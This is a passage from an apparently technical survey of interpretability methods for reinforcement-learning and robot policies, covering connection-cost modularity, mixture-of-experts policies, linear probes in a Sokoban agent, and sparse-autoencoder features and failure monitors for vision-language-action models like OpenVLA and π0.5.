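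Ordinary training does little to encourage such groups, so Soligo and colleagues penalised long connections while training policies for simple grid worlds. They then wrote a program to find the modules that formed, and damaged each module to see what it did.

### Making long connections expensive

The idea comes from brains, where long connections take up space and energy. Soligo and colleagues give each neuron a position on a flat sheet. Neighbouring layers lie one unit apart, and the neurons of each layer spread evenly across a width of one unit. Training then adds a connection cost to the loss:

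L_cc = λ × sum over all weights of log((d_ij − d_s) × |w_ij| + 1)

d_ij = √((x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)²)

Here |w_ij| is the size of the weight between neurons i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. (The paper prints a plus sign between y_i and y_j, but its stated distances, from 1 to √2, require a minus.) Subtracting the constant d_s, which is 0.95, reduces the longest distance from √2 to 0.46 and the shortest from 1 to 0.05, so the longest connection counts about nine times as much as the shortest instead of 1.41 times.

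A weight of 2 therefore adds 0.10 to the penalty on the shortest connection and 0.66 on the longest. The logarithm also makes the penalty for one large weight smaller than for several small ones with the same total. Two weights of 1 on the longest connections add 0.76 together, compared with 0.66 for a single weight of 2. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases, so the logarithm favors removing weak connections more strongly.

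Neurons that work together may start far apart, so the program regularly takes the ten neurons in each layer with the largest total weight, tries swapping each with every other neuron in its layer, and keeps the swap that lowers the distance penalty most. Each neuron keeps its weights when it moves, so a swap changes the penalty but not the policy. The program also rearranges the inputs and actions, and in the trained networks the input coordinates for each axis ended up aligned with the actions that move along that axis.

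The program phases in the penalty between 20% and 30% of the way through training, after the agent has learned something useful. After 4 million steps, the program prunes every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer, along with the weakest neurons. The agent then trains for 2 million more steps without the penalty.

### Finding the modules

Suppose a small network has two inputs, the goal's horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. It has two hidden neurons and two outputs, one for horizontal and one for vertical moves. These are its weights (invented for the example):

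| Connection | Weight |
|---|---|
| Horizontal distance to h₁ | 3 |
| h₁ to horizontal move | 2 |
| Vertical distance to h₂ | 2 |
| h₂ to vertical move | 2 |
| Horizontal distance to h₂ | 0.5 |
| h₁ to vertical move | 0.5 |

The natural split is into a horizontal module around h₁ and a vertical one around h₂. The Louvain method, a standard way to find groups in networks of any kind, looks for the split with the highest modularity:

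Q = (1 / 2m) × sum of (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m) over all i and j in the same module

A_ij is the size of the weight between i and j, k_i is the sum of the weights attached to i, and m is the sum of all weights in the network. The second term is the weight expected between i and j by chance, so Q is high when modules contain more weight than expected by chance. Q is 0.395 for the split above.

Louvain starts with every neuron in its own group, moves neurons between groups as long as this raises Q, then treats each group as a single unit and repeats. Researchers don't have to choose the number of groups, but it depends on the formula for Q. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) uses Louvain to group parts of transformer networks by their activity. It multiplies the chance term in Q by an adjustable factor, and larger factors tend to produce more and smaller groups.

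The method works badly on layered networks because the chance term assumes that any two neurons could be connected. In the example, the horizontal distance has a total weight of 3.5 and the horizontal move has 2, so the expected weight between them is 3.5 × 2 / 20 = 0.35. The actual weight is zero, since inputs never connect directly to actions. This counts against putting the two in one module, although they are the two ends of the same route. Louvain therefore tends to split modules into pieces that span only a layer or two. It also tends to group an input with all the first-layer neurons it feeds, even if those neurons serve different functions.

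Soligo and colleagues correct this by leaving the inputs out at first and then attaching each one to the group it connects to most strongly. The program next merges neighbouring groups for as long as this raises the sum of two scores. One score is isolation:

isolation = weight inside the module ÷ (weight inside + weight crossing its border)

The horizontal module in the example has an isolation of 5 / (5 + 1) = 0.83 and the vertical one has 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80, for an average of 0.82. A single module containing the whole network would score a meaningless 1, so the paper sets the score to 0 in that case.

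The other score uses activations. The program runs the agent for 10,000 episodes, measures how strongly the activations of each pair of neurons correlate, and groups the neurons by these correlations, which can link neurons in any two layers. It then compares this grouping with the one based on weights. An agreement of 1 means the two groupings are identical, and about 0 means they match no better than chance.

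| Strength of the cost (λ) | Isolation, plain Louvain | Isolation, corrected | Agreement, plain Louvain | Agreement, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.525 | 0.775 | 0.165 | 0.237 |
| 0.07 | 0.729 | 0.945 | 0.310 | 0.625 |
| 0.15 | 0.803 | 0.949 | 0.383 | 0.825 |

The corrected method merges groups to raise these scores, so it was almost certain to score higher in this comparison. The change from the top row to the bottom is more informative, and suggests that a stronger connection cost produces clearer modules.

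### Three grid worlds

Soligo and colleagues tested the method on three MiniGrid tasks, using policies with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In the first, the agent must reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 × 4 grid. In the second, it must reach a goal on the same grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third is a three-dimensional version of the second, on a 3 × 3 × 2 grid. The agent receives the coordinates of each object relative to its own position. The table compares the networks in which modules first appeared with networks trained without the cost.

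| Task | Fewer parameters | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the key | 89% | 0.8% |
| Avoid obstacles | 90.5% | 11.4% |
| Avoid obstacles in 3D | 96.5% | 12.5% |

Training also took 17% longer. One module formed for each axis of movement. In the key task, both modules kept using the input that identifies the correct key, because both need it.

A stronger penalty separated the modules completely in the two obstacle tasks, but the networks also relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles'. When Soligo and colleagues raised the penalty further, the policy used only the goal's position. This is a serious side effect for anyone who wants a readable policy for safety reasons, because the penalty can make the policy ignore the inputs it needs to avoid a collision.

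### Damaging one module at a time

Soligo and colleagues tested what a module does by disabling or reversing it. They disabled it by replacing all its parameters with −50, and reversed it by flipping their signs. Disabling one module in the 3D task cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key task, disabling the vertical module cut vertical moves by 95%.

| Change to the key-task network | Vertical moves | Horizontal moves | Success rate |
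|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.03% | 48.97% | 94% |
| Vertical module disabled | 2.38% | 97.62% | 35% |
| Horizontal module disabled | 97.05% | 2.95% | 39% |
| Vertical module reversed | 98.64% | 1.36% | 14% |
| Horizontal module reversed | 1.07% | 98.93% | 8% |

These percentages are shares of all moves, and damage to a module also makes episodes much longer. The paper reports the proportion of moves that ended an episode, which implies an average length of about 2.6 moves for the intact network and 54 with the vertical module disabled. The agent therefore made about 1.3 vertical moves per episode in both cases. The vertical share fell because the damaged agent added about fifty horizontal moves, presumably while stuck. A cleaner test would compare the moves the intact and damaged networks choose in the same states.

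Reversing the modules gives better evidence for the labels. With the vertical module reversed, the agent moved up and down almost constantly but rarely reached the key with a vertical move. In the intact network, vertical moves that ended an episode had 37 successes for every failure. With the module reversed, they had 103 failures for every success. The module evidently controls the direction of vertical movement.

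Soligo and colleagues also conclude that the remaining modules still make good decisions after one is disabled, because the share of moves that end in failure does not rise. This conclusion again depends on counting failures per move rather than per episode. In the 3D task, disabling the forward-and-backward module raised the failure rate from 23% to 60% of episodes, and the average episode grew from 2.6 to 25 moves. Given that average, at most about a quarter of episodes can have reached the 100-move limit, so at least 35% ended in a collision. An operator could not safely switch off a module and leave the rest of the policy running.

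### A flaw in a Pong agent

The same training exposed a weakness in the 37-parameter Pong policy from the previous section. Pruning had cut the policy from 435 parameters but left strong connections from the input that gives the opponent's paddle position. The opponent in this version always follows the ball, so the agent could use the paddle's position as a stand-in for the ball's. The agent would probably play badly against an opponent that moved differently. Soligo and colleagues retrained it without that input, and it could still win every game, though its scores varied more between runs.

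This is a good example of a person learning something important from a network's weights. But the Pong agent moves along only one axis and formed a single module, so sparsity and named inputs made this possible, rather than the grouping into modules. Delfosse and colleagues had already reported the flaw in 2024, so the people looking at the network knew what to look for.

### Larger policies

Soligo and colleagues argue that modules scale better than neurons because the number of units a person examines can stay small as a network grows. Finding the modules should be feasible. Two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons contain about 33.6 million pairs of neurons, and a computer can easily calculate a correlation for each pair.

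The experiments provide less evidence on whether large policies would form modules worth finding. Assuming pruning removed the same share of weights from every layer, between 36 and 113 of the 1,024 weights between the hidden layers remained, few enough for a patient engineer to read without modules. Moving on a grid also splits naturally into movement along each axis. Driving or handling objects may not split so neatly, and Soligo and colleagues expect modules to be less independent in complex applications.

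Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, show that separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions. They built networks from two 25-neuron modules, gave each module its own handwritten digit to recognise, and varied the number of connections between them. Even with Q above 0.4 (fewer than 11% of the possible connections between the modules), each module specialised only weakly in its own digit. Specialisation appeared when the two parts of the task were independent and neurons or connections were scarce. In grid navigation, the parts of the task are unusually independent, and the penalty on connections keeps connections scarce.

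A network can also keep functions separate without using separate groups of neurons for them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained networks on several cognitive tasks and looked for double dissociations, in which removing one part harms only the first task and removing another harms only the second. They scored how cleanly two of the tasks could be separated. In networks with tanh neurons, a common type, dividing up the neurons gave a score of 0.00. Dividing up directions in the activations, each of which can involve every neuron, gave up to 0.47. In networks with softplus neurons, which resemble ReLUs, dividing up the neurons gave 0.59. Depending on how the network was built, a search for groups of neurons may therefore miss functions that are clearly separate.

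As with pruning, the explanation applies only to the retrained policy, not the original. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), a study of image classifiers, describes a similar loss of accuracy from modular weights and proposes forming modules through learned routing instead.

Some designers assign the modules before training. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam, 2026) gives each action its own community of neurons, so nobody has to search for the modules. These networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, beat a comparable layered network at pole balancing and lunar landing and matched it at swinging up a pendulum, so modules evidently don't have to reduce performance. A person can see which action a community produces, such as firing the left engine, but the label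 doesn't explain why the community produces it.

### Eight formulas and a router

A mixture-of-experts policy has a division of labour built in. It contains several smaller policies, the experts, and a router that decides which of them act in each state. Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025), in *SMOSE*, made every part simple enough to read. Their policies have eight experts, and both the experts and the router are plain weighted sums of the inputs:

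score of expert m = Θ_m · s

action = θ_m · s, for the expert m with the highest score

Here s is the state, Θ_m holds the router's weights for expert m, and θ_m holds that expert's own weights. Only one expert acts at a time, so a person checking a decision needs to read only the router and one formula. Vincze and colleagues compared these policies with ordinary networks trained by the same algorithm on simulated robots.

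| Task | Parameters used per decision | Parameters in total | SMOSE return | Ordinary network of similar total size | Ordinary network with about 70,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 360 | 1,872 | 4,224 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 168 | 672 | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 672 | 3,808 | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| HalfCheetah | 360 | 1,872 | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | 144 | 480 | −5.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
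| Swimmer | 108 | 360 | 45.4 | 71.9 | 68.6 |

The ordinary network of similar size did better than SMOSE on every task except Walker2d. On Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Swimmer, SMOSE scored 13% to 37% lower. The readable design lowered performance, but SMOSE outperformed earlier interpretable policies on five of the six tasks.

Vincze and colleagues work through all eight experts for Reacher, a two-jointed arm that must bring its fingertip to a target. Keeping only the large weights, expert 8 is

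score = −2.6 y_T + 10.3 Δy

torque on joint 1 = 3.6 x_T − 2.2 Δx

torque on joint 2 = 4.4 Δy

where x_T and y_T are the target's coordinates, and Δx and Δy are the fingertip's coordinates minus the target's. Suppose the target is at (0.1, −0.1) and the fingertip is 0.1 directly above it. Expert 8 scores 0.26 + 1.03 = 1.29, just ahead of expert 2 with 1.18, and applies torques of 0.36 and 0.44. A person can easily do this by hand.

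Explaining the result is harder. Whether a torque on joint 2 raises or lowers the fingertip depends on the arm's current angles, which these formulas leave out, yet Vincze and colleagues describe the torque as moving the arm away from the target vertically. They also suggest that expert 3 moves away from the target to build momentum for the experts that follow, which is a guess about what the arm does over several steps. Each expert passes Lipton's test of simulatability, but its purpose remains uncertain.

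Vincze and colleagues chose eight experts as a compromise between performance and readability, and they penalized the router during training for using the experts unequally. The router's use of all eight experts therefore does not show that reaching for a target involves eight skills.

### Experts in walking robots and robot arms

*MoE-Loco* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for a real four-legged robot that adds together the outputs of six neural networks, called experts, in changing proportions. The robot completed 88% of runs on a mixed obstacle course, compared with 57% for an ordinary network with as many parameters. One expert seemed to handle balance and another to lift a front leg. When Huang and colleagues switched off the other four and doubled the influence of the leg-lifting expert, the robot walked while kicking a ball. This is good evidence for these two labels,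 because a new behaviour was correctly predicted from them.

Each expert still has 49,152 weights between its layers, so a person can read only its label. *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (2024) found that one enlarged expert performed as well as several normal ones, so a better score doesn't show that the experts divide the work.

Experts may not specialise unless training pushes them to. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CMoE*, found that the experts in an ordinary mixture for a humanoid robot contributed in nearly the same proportions on every terrain. They added a loss that rewards similar proportions on the same terrain and different ones on different terrains. One expert then became active mainly where the ground rose. When that expert was removed, the robot stumbled when climbing stairs but could still walk down them. To show a double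 dissociation, they would also have needed to remove the expert for descending ground.

Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) also applied this approach to a vision-language-action policy in *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*, adding 16 experts and training the policy on demonstrations. The router picks an expert for each short stretch of movement. Some experts matched recognisable phases, such as grasping a handle, carrying an object to its place, or letting go and pulling back. The policy performed about as well as one without experts.

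Shah and colleagues also overrode the router in a task where it never normally chose the grasping expert. Forcing it to choose that expert made the arm grasp the mug, while forcing it to choose another made the arm move away. In one failed task, an operator could tell from the sequence of experts, without seeing the weights, that the robot had tried to grasp and move a cup more than five times.

But six of the 16 experts were largely unused, many of the others had no clear meaning, and some occasionally did things unrelated to their apparent skill. The experts are also only small adjustments to one part of the network that produces the movements. They all share the much larger model that interprets the camera images and the instruction. If that model misreads the scene and the robot reaches for the wrong mug, the record will show only a normal grasp.

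## Reading features of the network's activity instead of its weights

The experts in Shah and colleagues' robot policy gave an operator something to read, but they all relied on a larger model whose representation of the scene the operator could not read. To find out what such a model represents, researchers can record its activations while it runs and look for patterns that match something a person recognises, such as a mug being in the gripper. A feature is a direction in the activations that represents one such property.

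A network has far fewer activations than weights. In REVEAL-IT's household agent, 12,288 weights connect 256 neurons, so each decision involves only 256 activations. But activations change with every state, so a general claim about the policy needs many recordings and may still fail in a state that nobody recorded. Raw activations are also hard to read because of superposition, in which one neuron often takes part in several features.

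### Asking about one property

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

In the pole network, a probe with weights of −1 for h₁ and 1 for h₂ scores −0.7 in the first example and 1.4 in the second, so a positive score could mean "falling to the left". To find such weights, researchers run the agent, label each recording of its activity with the right answer and fit the probe to the labels.

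In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether an agent plans ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. One bad push can make the level impossible. The agent has no built-in model of the game. It has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square, and it updates these numbers three times before each move.

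For each square, Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict which direction the agent would next step onto the square from, and another to predict which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe's output is one of four directions or "never", so it has 5 × 32 = 160 weights. They took the labels from the agent's later actions in 3,000 episodes.

A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself, even if the agent never does. Bush and colleagues therefore trained similar probes on the board alone, and these did much worse. Probes that read the agent's activity at one square barely improved when they were also given its activity at the eight neighbouring squares, so the agent apparently stores its plan for a square at that square.

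A person can read the result as arrows drawn on the board. The arrows mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets, though some plans have a gap. In some levels, the agent seemed to start with a short route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five moves before acting, the arrows came to match its later behaviour more closely.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, they built levels with a short and a long route. They then added the probes' weights to the activations to mark the short route as "never" and point the agent or the box towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after this change, and after adding random vectors of similar size instead.

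| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the arrows show part of how the agent chooses its moves. But random vectors also worked about a third of the time in several cases, so some of the effect may come from any disturbance to the short route. Probes also detect only what researchers thought to look for. On a grid, it was natural to guess that a plan would consist of directions on squares, but there is no equally obvious guess for a robot arm.

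Probes have worked on larger reinforcement-learning networks too. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang found that linear probes could recover object positions and scores from two networks that simulate Atari games. More complex probes did only slightly better.

### From activity back to weights

Once people know what the activations represent, the weights between them may become easier to understand. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that some of the numbers a Sokoban agent stores for each square show its plan directly, without a probe. The paper then examined the weights that connect these numbers, to explain how the agent extends a path from one square to the next. For example, if one number represents "push right here" and another represents "push right on the next square", the weight between them might help extend the path to the right.

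*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) also linked activity to weights. DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and has to remember things it can no longer see. Sobotka found that its memory uses only a few active values at a time, and that a subnetwork with as little as 0.16% of the parameters could keep the agent's full performance. Changing the agent's behaviour through these subnetworks worked 90% of the time on average.

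In a network with 80 million parameters, 0.16% would still be 128,000 weights. Sobotka also found that the masks could improve agents that had not finished training. Such a mask changes the policy as well as describing it, much as the earlier masks over random weights created a skill.

### Finding features without choosing them first

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told what they are. It is a second network with an encoder and a decoder, trained on recorded activations. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, one for each feature:

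f = ReLU(Wx + b)

The decoder gives each feature a direction u and rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features:

x̂ = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + c

Here b and c are learned constants. Training reduces a loss that penalises both poor copies and long descriptions:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

In the earlier example with two neurons and three features, the directions were wall = (1, 0), key = (−0.5, 0.87) and door = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the autoencoder has found these directions, its encoder uses the same numbers as weights, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1.

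When only the key is in view, the neurons' activations are (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder's three sums are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into (0, 1, 0). The decoder rebuilds the activations exactly, so the only loss is the penalty of 0.1. The description (1, 2, 1) would rebuild them just as well, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but its penalty would be 0.4. The penalty therefore favours the first description, "key", which a person would also prefer.

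When the wall and the key are both in view, the neurons' activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0). The encoder identifies the right two features, but the decoder reconstructs only (0.25, 0.44), half the original signal. An autoencoder can therefore identify the correct features and still lose information that the policy uses.

The full set of directions is called a dictionary. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 32,768 features for OpenVLA layers that are 4,096 numbers wide. They kept only the strongest features, about 64 for each vector, instead of using a penalty.

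### Giving a feature a name

The directions that the autoencoder finds have no names. Traditionally, a person names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common. The resulting name can be convincing but still fail on new inputs, as most of the rules for single weights did in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, replaced the person with a fixed rule. They listed possible names in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and had labels for when each was true. They then measured how well each name fitted each feature:

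precision = share of the feature's active moments when the name is true

recall = share of the moments when the name is true that activate the feature

If a "bowl grasped" feature is active in 50 frames and the robot is holding the bowl in 46 of them, precision is 0.92. If the robot holds the bowl in 200 frames in total, recall is only 0.23. The name is nearly always right when the feature is active, but the feature is inactive in most frames where the robot holds the bowl. Ahmed and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.9 and a minimum recall, and each name had to meet both thresholds again on runs that weren't used to choose it. Some names for OpenVLA's features held up on a task that the autoencoder had never seen, but no names for single neurons did under the same rule.

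Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a task where they knew what the agent had to work out. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sorts nine objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a hidden rule, here one of two. Circles, for example, belong in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The rules differ on every shape, so the response to the first move reveals which one applies. The agent, a small six-layer transformer, learned to try one rule and switch if the game rejected the move.

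One feature was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was guessing between two rules. Another feature was active when the agent correctly put squares in bucket 2. The features with a precision of at least 0.8 together covered 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and every decision involving a given bucket.

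The groups of features were less precise than their members. When at least one feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time. Suppose four features are all active on the same 80 decisions where the agent chose the bucket, and each is also active on 20 different decisions where it didn't. Each feature has a precision of 0.8, but the group's precision is 80 ÷ 160 = 0.5. Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, which made it more likely to find features for shapes and buckets. They did not test whether changing a feature changed the agent's moves.

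### Switching features on and off

To test whether the policy uses a feature, researchers can change its value while the policy runs. Jin and colleagues multiply the feature by a chosen factor and add only the resulting difference to the activations:

new activations = old activations + decoder(changed features) − decoder(original features)

In the two-neuron example, switching off "key" while the wall and the key are in view changes the neurons from (0.5, 0.87) to (0.75, 0.44). A later key detector falls to zero, as intended, but the wall detector rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Because the directions overlap, changing one feature can affect what the network represents about another. It is therefore important to compare the results with those of random changes of the same size.

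Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to steer robot policies in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They used neurons instead of sparse autoencoders, because sparse autoencoders need a lot of data and give different results with different datasets. The policies had started out as language models, so the researchers could translate each neuron's outgoing weights into the words they favoured. They counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 words had something in common. This is a way to read many weights at once, but it works only in a network that already has a vocabulary.

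Häon and colleagues picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons associated with words suggesting "fast" or "slow" and fixed their activations at a high value. In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved 27.73% further on average with the fast group than with the slow one. On a real arm running a different policy, the "low" neurons produced the lowest movements and the "slow" neurons produced the slowest planned ones, while the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. They warn that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron associated with "up" may act differently in another task.

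Ahmed and colleagues got much cleaner results with named features. OpenVLA had 14 features for directions of movement. For 12 of them, fixing the feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction on at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. Random directions in the network's activity had little effect on the arm's movement.

In the same test on another robot policy, π0.5, strengthening the feature for movement along +x unexpectedly cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature was reliably active before such movements, so its name was accurate, but an operator who strengthened it to move the arm along +x would have pushed the arm the other way.

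Jin and colleagues looked for important features by linking them to events in the gripper's movement. Their program finds turning points in the gripper's path, groups similar ones, such as grasps or releases, and ranks features by how sharply they change at those moments. Switching off a single top-ranked feature in OpenVLA's last layer lowered the model's success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while switching off random features made no difference.

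π0.5 has two parts, and they responded very differently. In the part that interprets images and instructions, switching off a single feature hardly affected success. In the part that produces movements, switching off one high-ranking feature usually reduced success to almost zero. A result that extreme shows that the robot needs the feature, but not what the feature is for, just as cutting a car's fuel line does not show that the fuel line steers.

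Smaller changes were more informative. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and it still succeeded in all 20 trials. Changing another feature raised the bowl by 6.1 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 30 trials. That feature came from the random comparison group, so the ranking had missed a feature with a clear and useful effect.

### What the dictionary leaves out

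Jin and colleagues also replaced OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's copy of them. At layer 16, the copy captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but losing the other 0.1% cut the robot's success rate from 68% to zero. At the last layer, the copy captured 99.5% of the variation, and the success rate was 34.8%.

OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 steps on a scale. A small error can push a choice to the wrong step, which affects what the robot sees next. Robots that failed usually ended up almost motionless. Their view then stopped changing, so nothing prompted them to move again. π0.5 produces continuous movements and kept a success rate above 95% with the copies in every layer tested.

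A close match guarantees no more here than it did for the simplified lander policies. The editing method above avoids the collapse by keeping the part of the activity that the copy misses, so the robot still depends on activity that no feature describes. Running the policy on the copy is a simple check, and anyone who offers a dictionary as an explanation should report the result.

### Warnings before a robot fails

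If features could predict failures in advance, an operator could use them without understanding the whole policy. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten household tasks, about half of them successful. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 features, with 64 active at a time, and used the features at each step to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

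They also estimated each failing attempt's point of no return by resetting the simulator to saved moments and letting the policy try again from there. They counted an attempt as past this point once the policy succeeded in no more than 10% of the retries. The table shows how the warnings performed at three alarm settings.

| Predicted chance of failure that triggers an alarm | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning time |
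|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Before the point of no return, the predictor rated a failing attempt as more likely to fail than a successful one 71% of the time. An operator using it would have to accept many false alarms or miss most failures. The figure for a predictor that used the raw activations was 65%, but with only 95 test attempts, the difference could be chance.

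Some single features were closely tied to whether an attempt succeeded. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and the robot was typically hovering almost still near its target. Other features are harder to interpret. OpenVLA fails 88% of the time at putting two moka pots on the stove, so a feature that responded only to moka pots would also seem to predict failure. The dictionary covers the policy's first layer, averaged over the camera image, so it may reflect the contents of the image more than the policy's choice of action.

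Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what happened when these features rose, then tested the descriptions on new clips. On average, a description ranked a clip that activated the feature above one that did not 76% of the time, compared with 58% when the descriptions were shuffled between features, though one description scored 42%, which is worse than guessing.

Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that uses only named features. It computes a weighted sum of how long each feature stays on and how often it switches. The sum splits exactly into one part per name, so the monitor can report which names caused an alarm. For example, if "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near the bowl" is off, the policy is about to close the gripper before it represents the bowl as within reach, whereas a video would show only that the gripper missed.

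With π0.5 in simulation, this monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the raw activations caught 95% of failures and raised false alarms on 6% of successful attempts. With OpenVLA, the two monitors performed about equally well. On a real robot, neither basic version was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator ended failing attempts within about two seconds.

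Features therefore add little to detection, and their main advantage is the explanation, which is still weak. A language model wrote a short diagnosis for each alarm, but for OpenVLA the diagnosis was right about the type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. Ahmed and colleagues think this is because their list of names covers too few stages of a task.

### How much is left to read

Jin and colleagues' dictionary for OpenVLA's last layer has 32,768 features, but only about 2,600 of them (8%) were ever active in the test tasks. At one minute per feature, a person could look at all the active ones in a little over a five-day work week of eight-hour days. Reading 1.45% of OpenVLA's weights at the same speed would take more than 800 years. A person would also need to name the features only once for each trained policy.

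But a dictionary covers one layer, and OpenVLA has 32. Each vector activates about 64 features, and each movement takes seven tokens, so a single layer produces about 450 activations per step. An attempt that lasts 520 steps, the limit in Rogers and colleagues' tests, would produce over 230,000 activations to read, not counting those for the image and the instruction. Nobody reads the roughly 268 million weights in the dictionary's own encoder and decoder.

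People therefore need software to choose what they see. Ahmed and colleagues' monitor reports only the named features that contributed most to an alarm. The report is short enough for an operator to read, but it omits any feature without a name.

### Unstable features and incomplete labels

A dictionary depends on its training data and on the random numbers that start the training. When Ahmed and colleagues trained two dictionaries for OpenVLA from different starting points, 81% to 83% of the named features appeared in both. These features are far more stable than a choice of weights that changes with every mask, but nearly one in five still depended on the random starting point.

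Features may also be too narrow to be useful. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Swann and colleagues that classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. The rest responded to particular scenes or episodes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to averaging all the vectors in a frame before training the dictionary. They kept the vectors separate and found many general features. Rogers and colleagues averaged over the image, so some of their features could also be too narrow.

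Better dictionaries would help, but researchers have trouble telling which ones are better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined a standard set of tests for language-model dictionaries. Two of the tests could give a dictionary lower scores as its training continued, as if an untrained dictionary were best. When Chanin compared four similar designs, only seven of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the designs from random variation. Four of those seven measured how well the dictionary copied the activations, and Jin and colleagues' results show that a good copy can guarantee little else about a dictionary.

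A feature can fail to respond to texts that fit its label, and a person would not notice this from examples that do activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model some texts that activate a feature, had it write similar ones, and checked whether these activated the feature too. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that did not activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals.

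One cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. A "mathematics" feature may stay inactive on a text about algebra because an "algebra" feature is already active, which keeps the description short. Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries, with up to a million features, missed more cases on average. A bigger dictionary can therefore give a person more features to read and less dependable labels.

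About 94% of the easily interpreted features responded to more than half of the new texts, so the problem affects a minority. It matters most when someone treats an inactive feature as evidence that something is absent. If a robot's "person nearby" feature is one of the unreliable ones, it may stay inactive when someone is there. Chanin and Tian and colleagues studied language models, and comparable tests on robot policies would need new scenes instead of new sentences.

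### Explaining a finished policy or building a readable one

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue that researchers should focus on explaining networks after training. They say that policies designed to be readable often perform worse, adapt poorly to complex tasks and may miss behaviour that emerges when several agents interact. Methods such as probes and sparse autoencoders work on an existing network without changing its design.

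The experiments support much of this. None of the fully readable policies in the previous two sections controls a robot from camera images, while researchers have found usable features in robot policies with billions of parameters. SMOSE's readable design also made it perform somewhat worse. But the same method is not always easy to apply to a new policy. Copies that were harmless in π0.5 disabled OpenVLA, and a named feature that steered OpenVLA correctly had the opposite effect in π0.5.

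The main objection is that features offer less assurance than weights, and Rudin's case for readable models rests on a similar concern. The planning policy's eight parameters were the whole network, so conclusions drawn from them held in every state. A dictionary of features cannot support conclusions about every state, because it leaves out part of the network's activity and some of its features miss cases they should detect.

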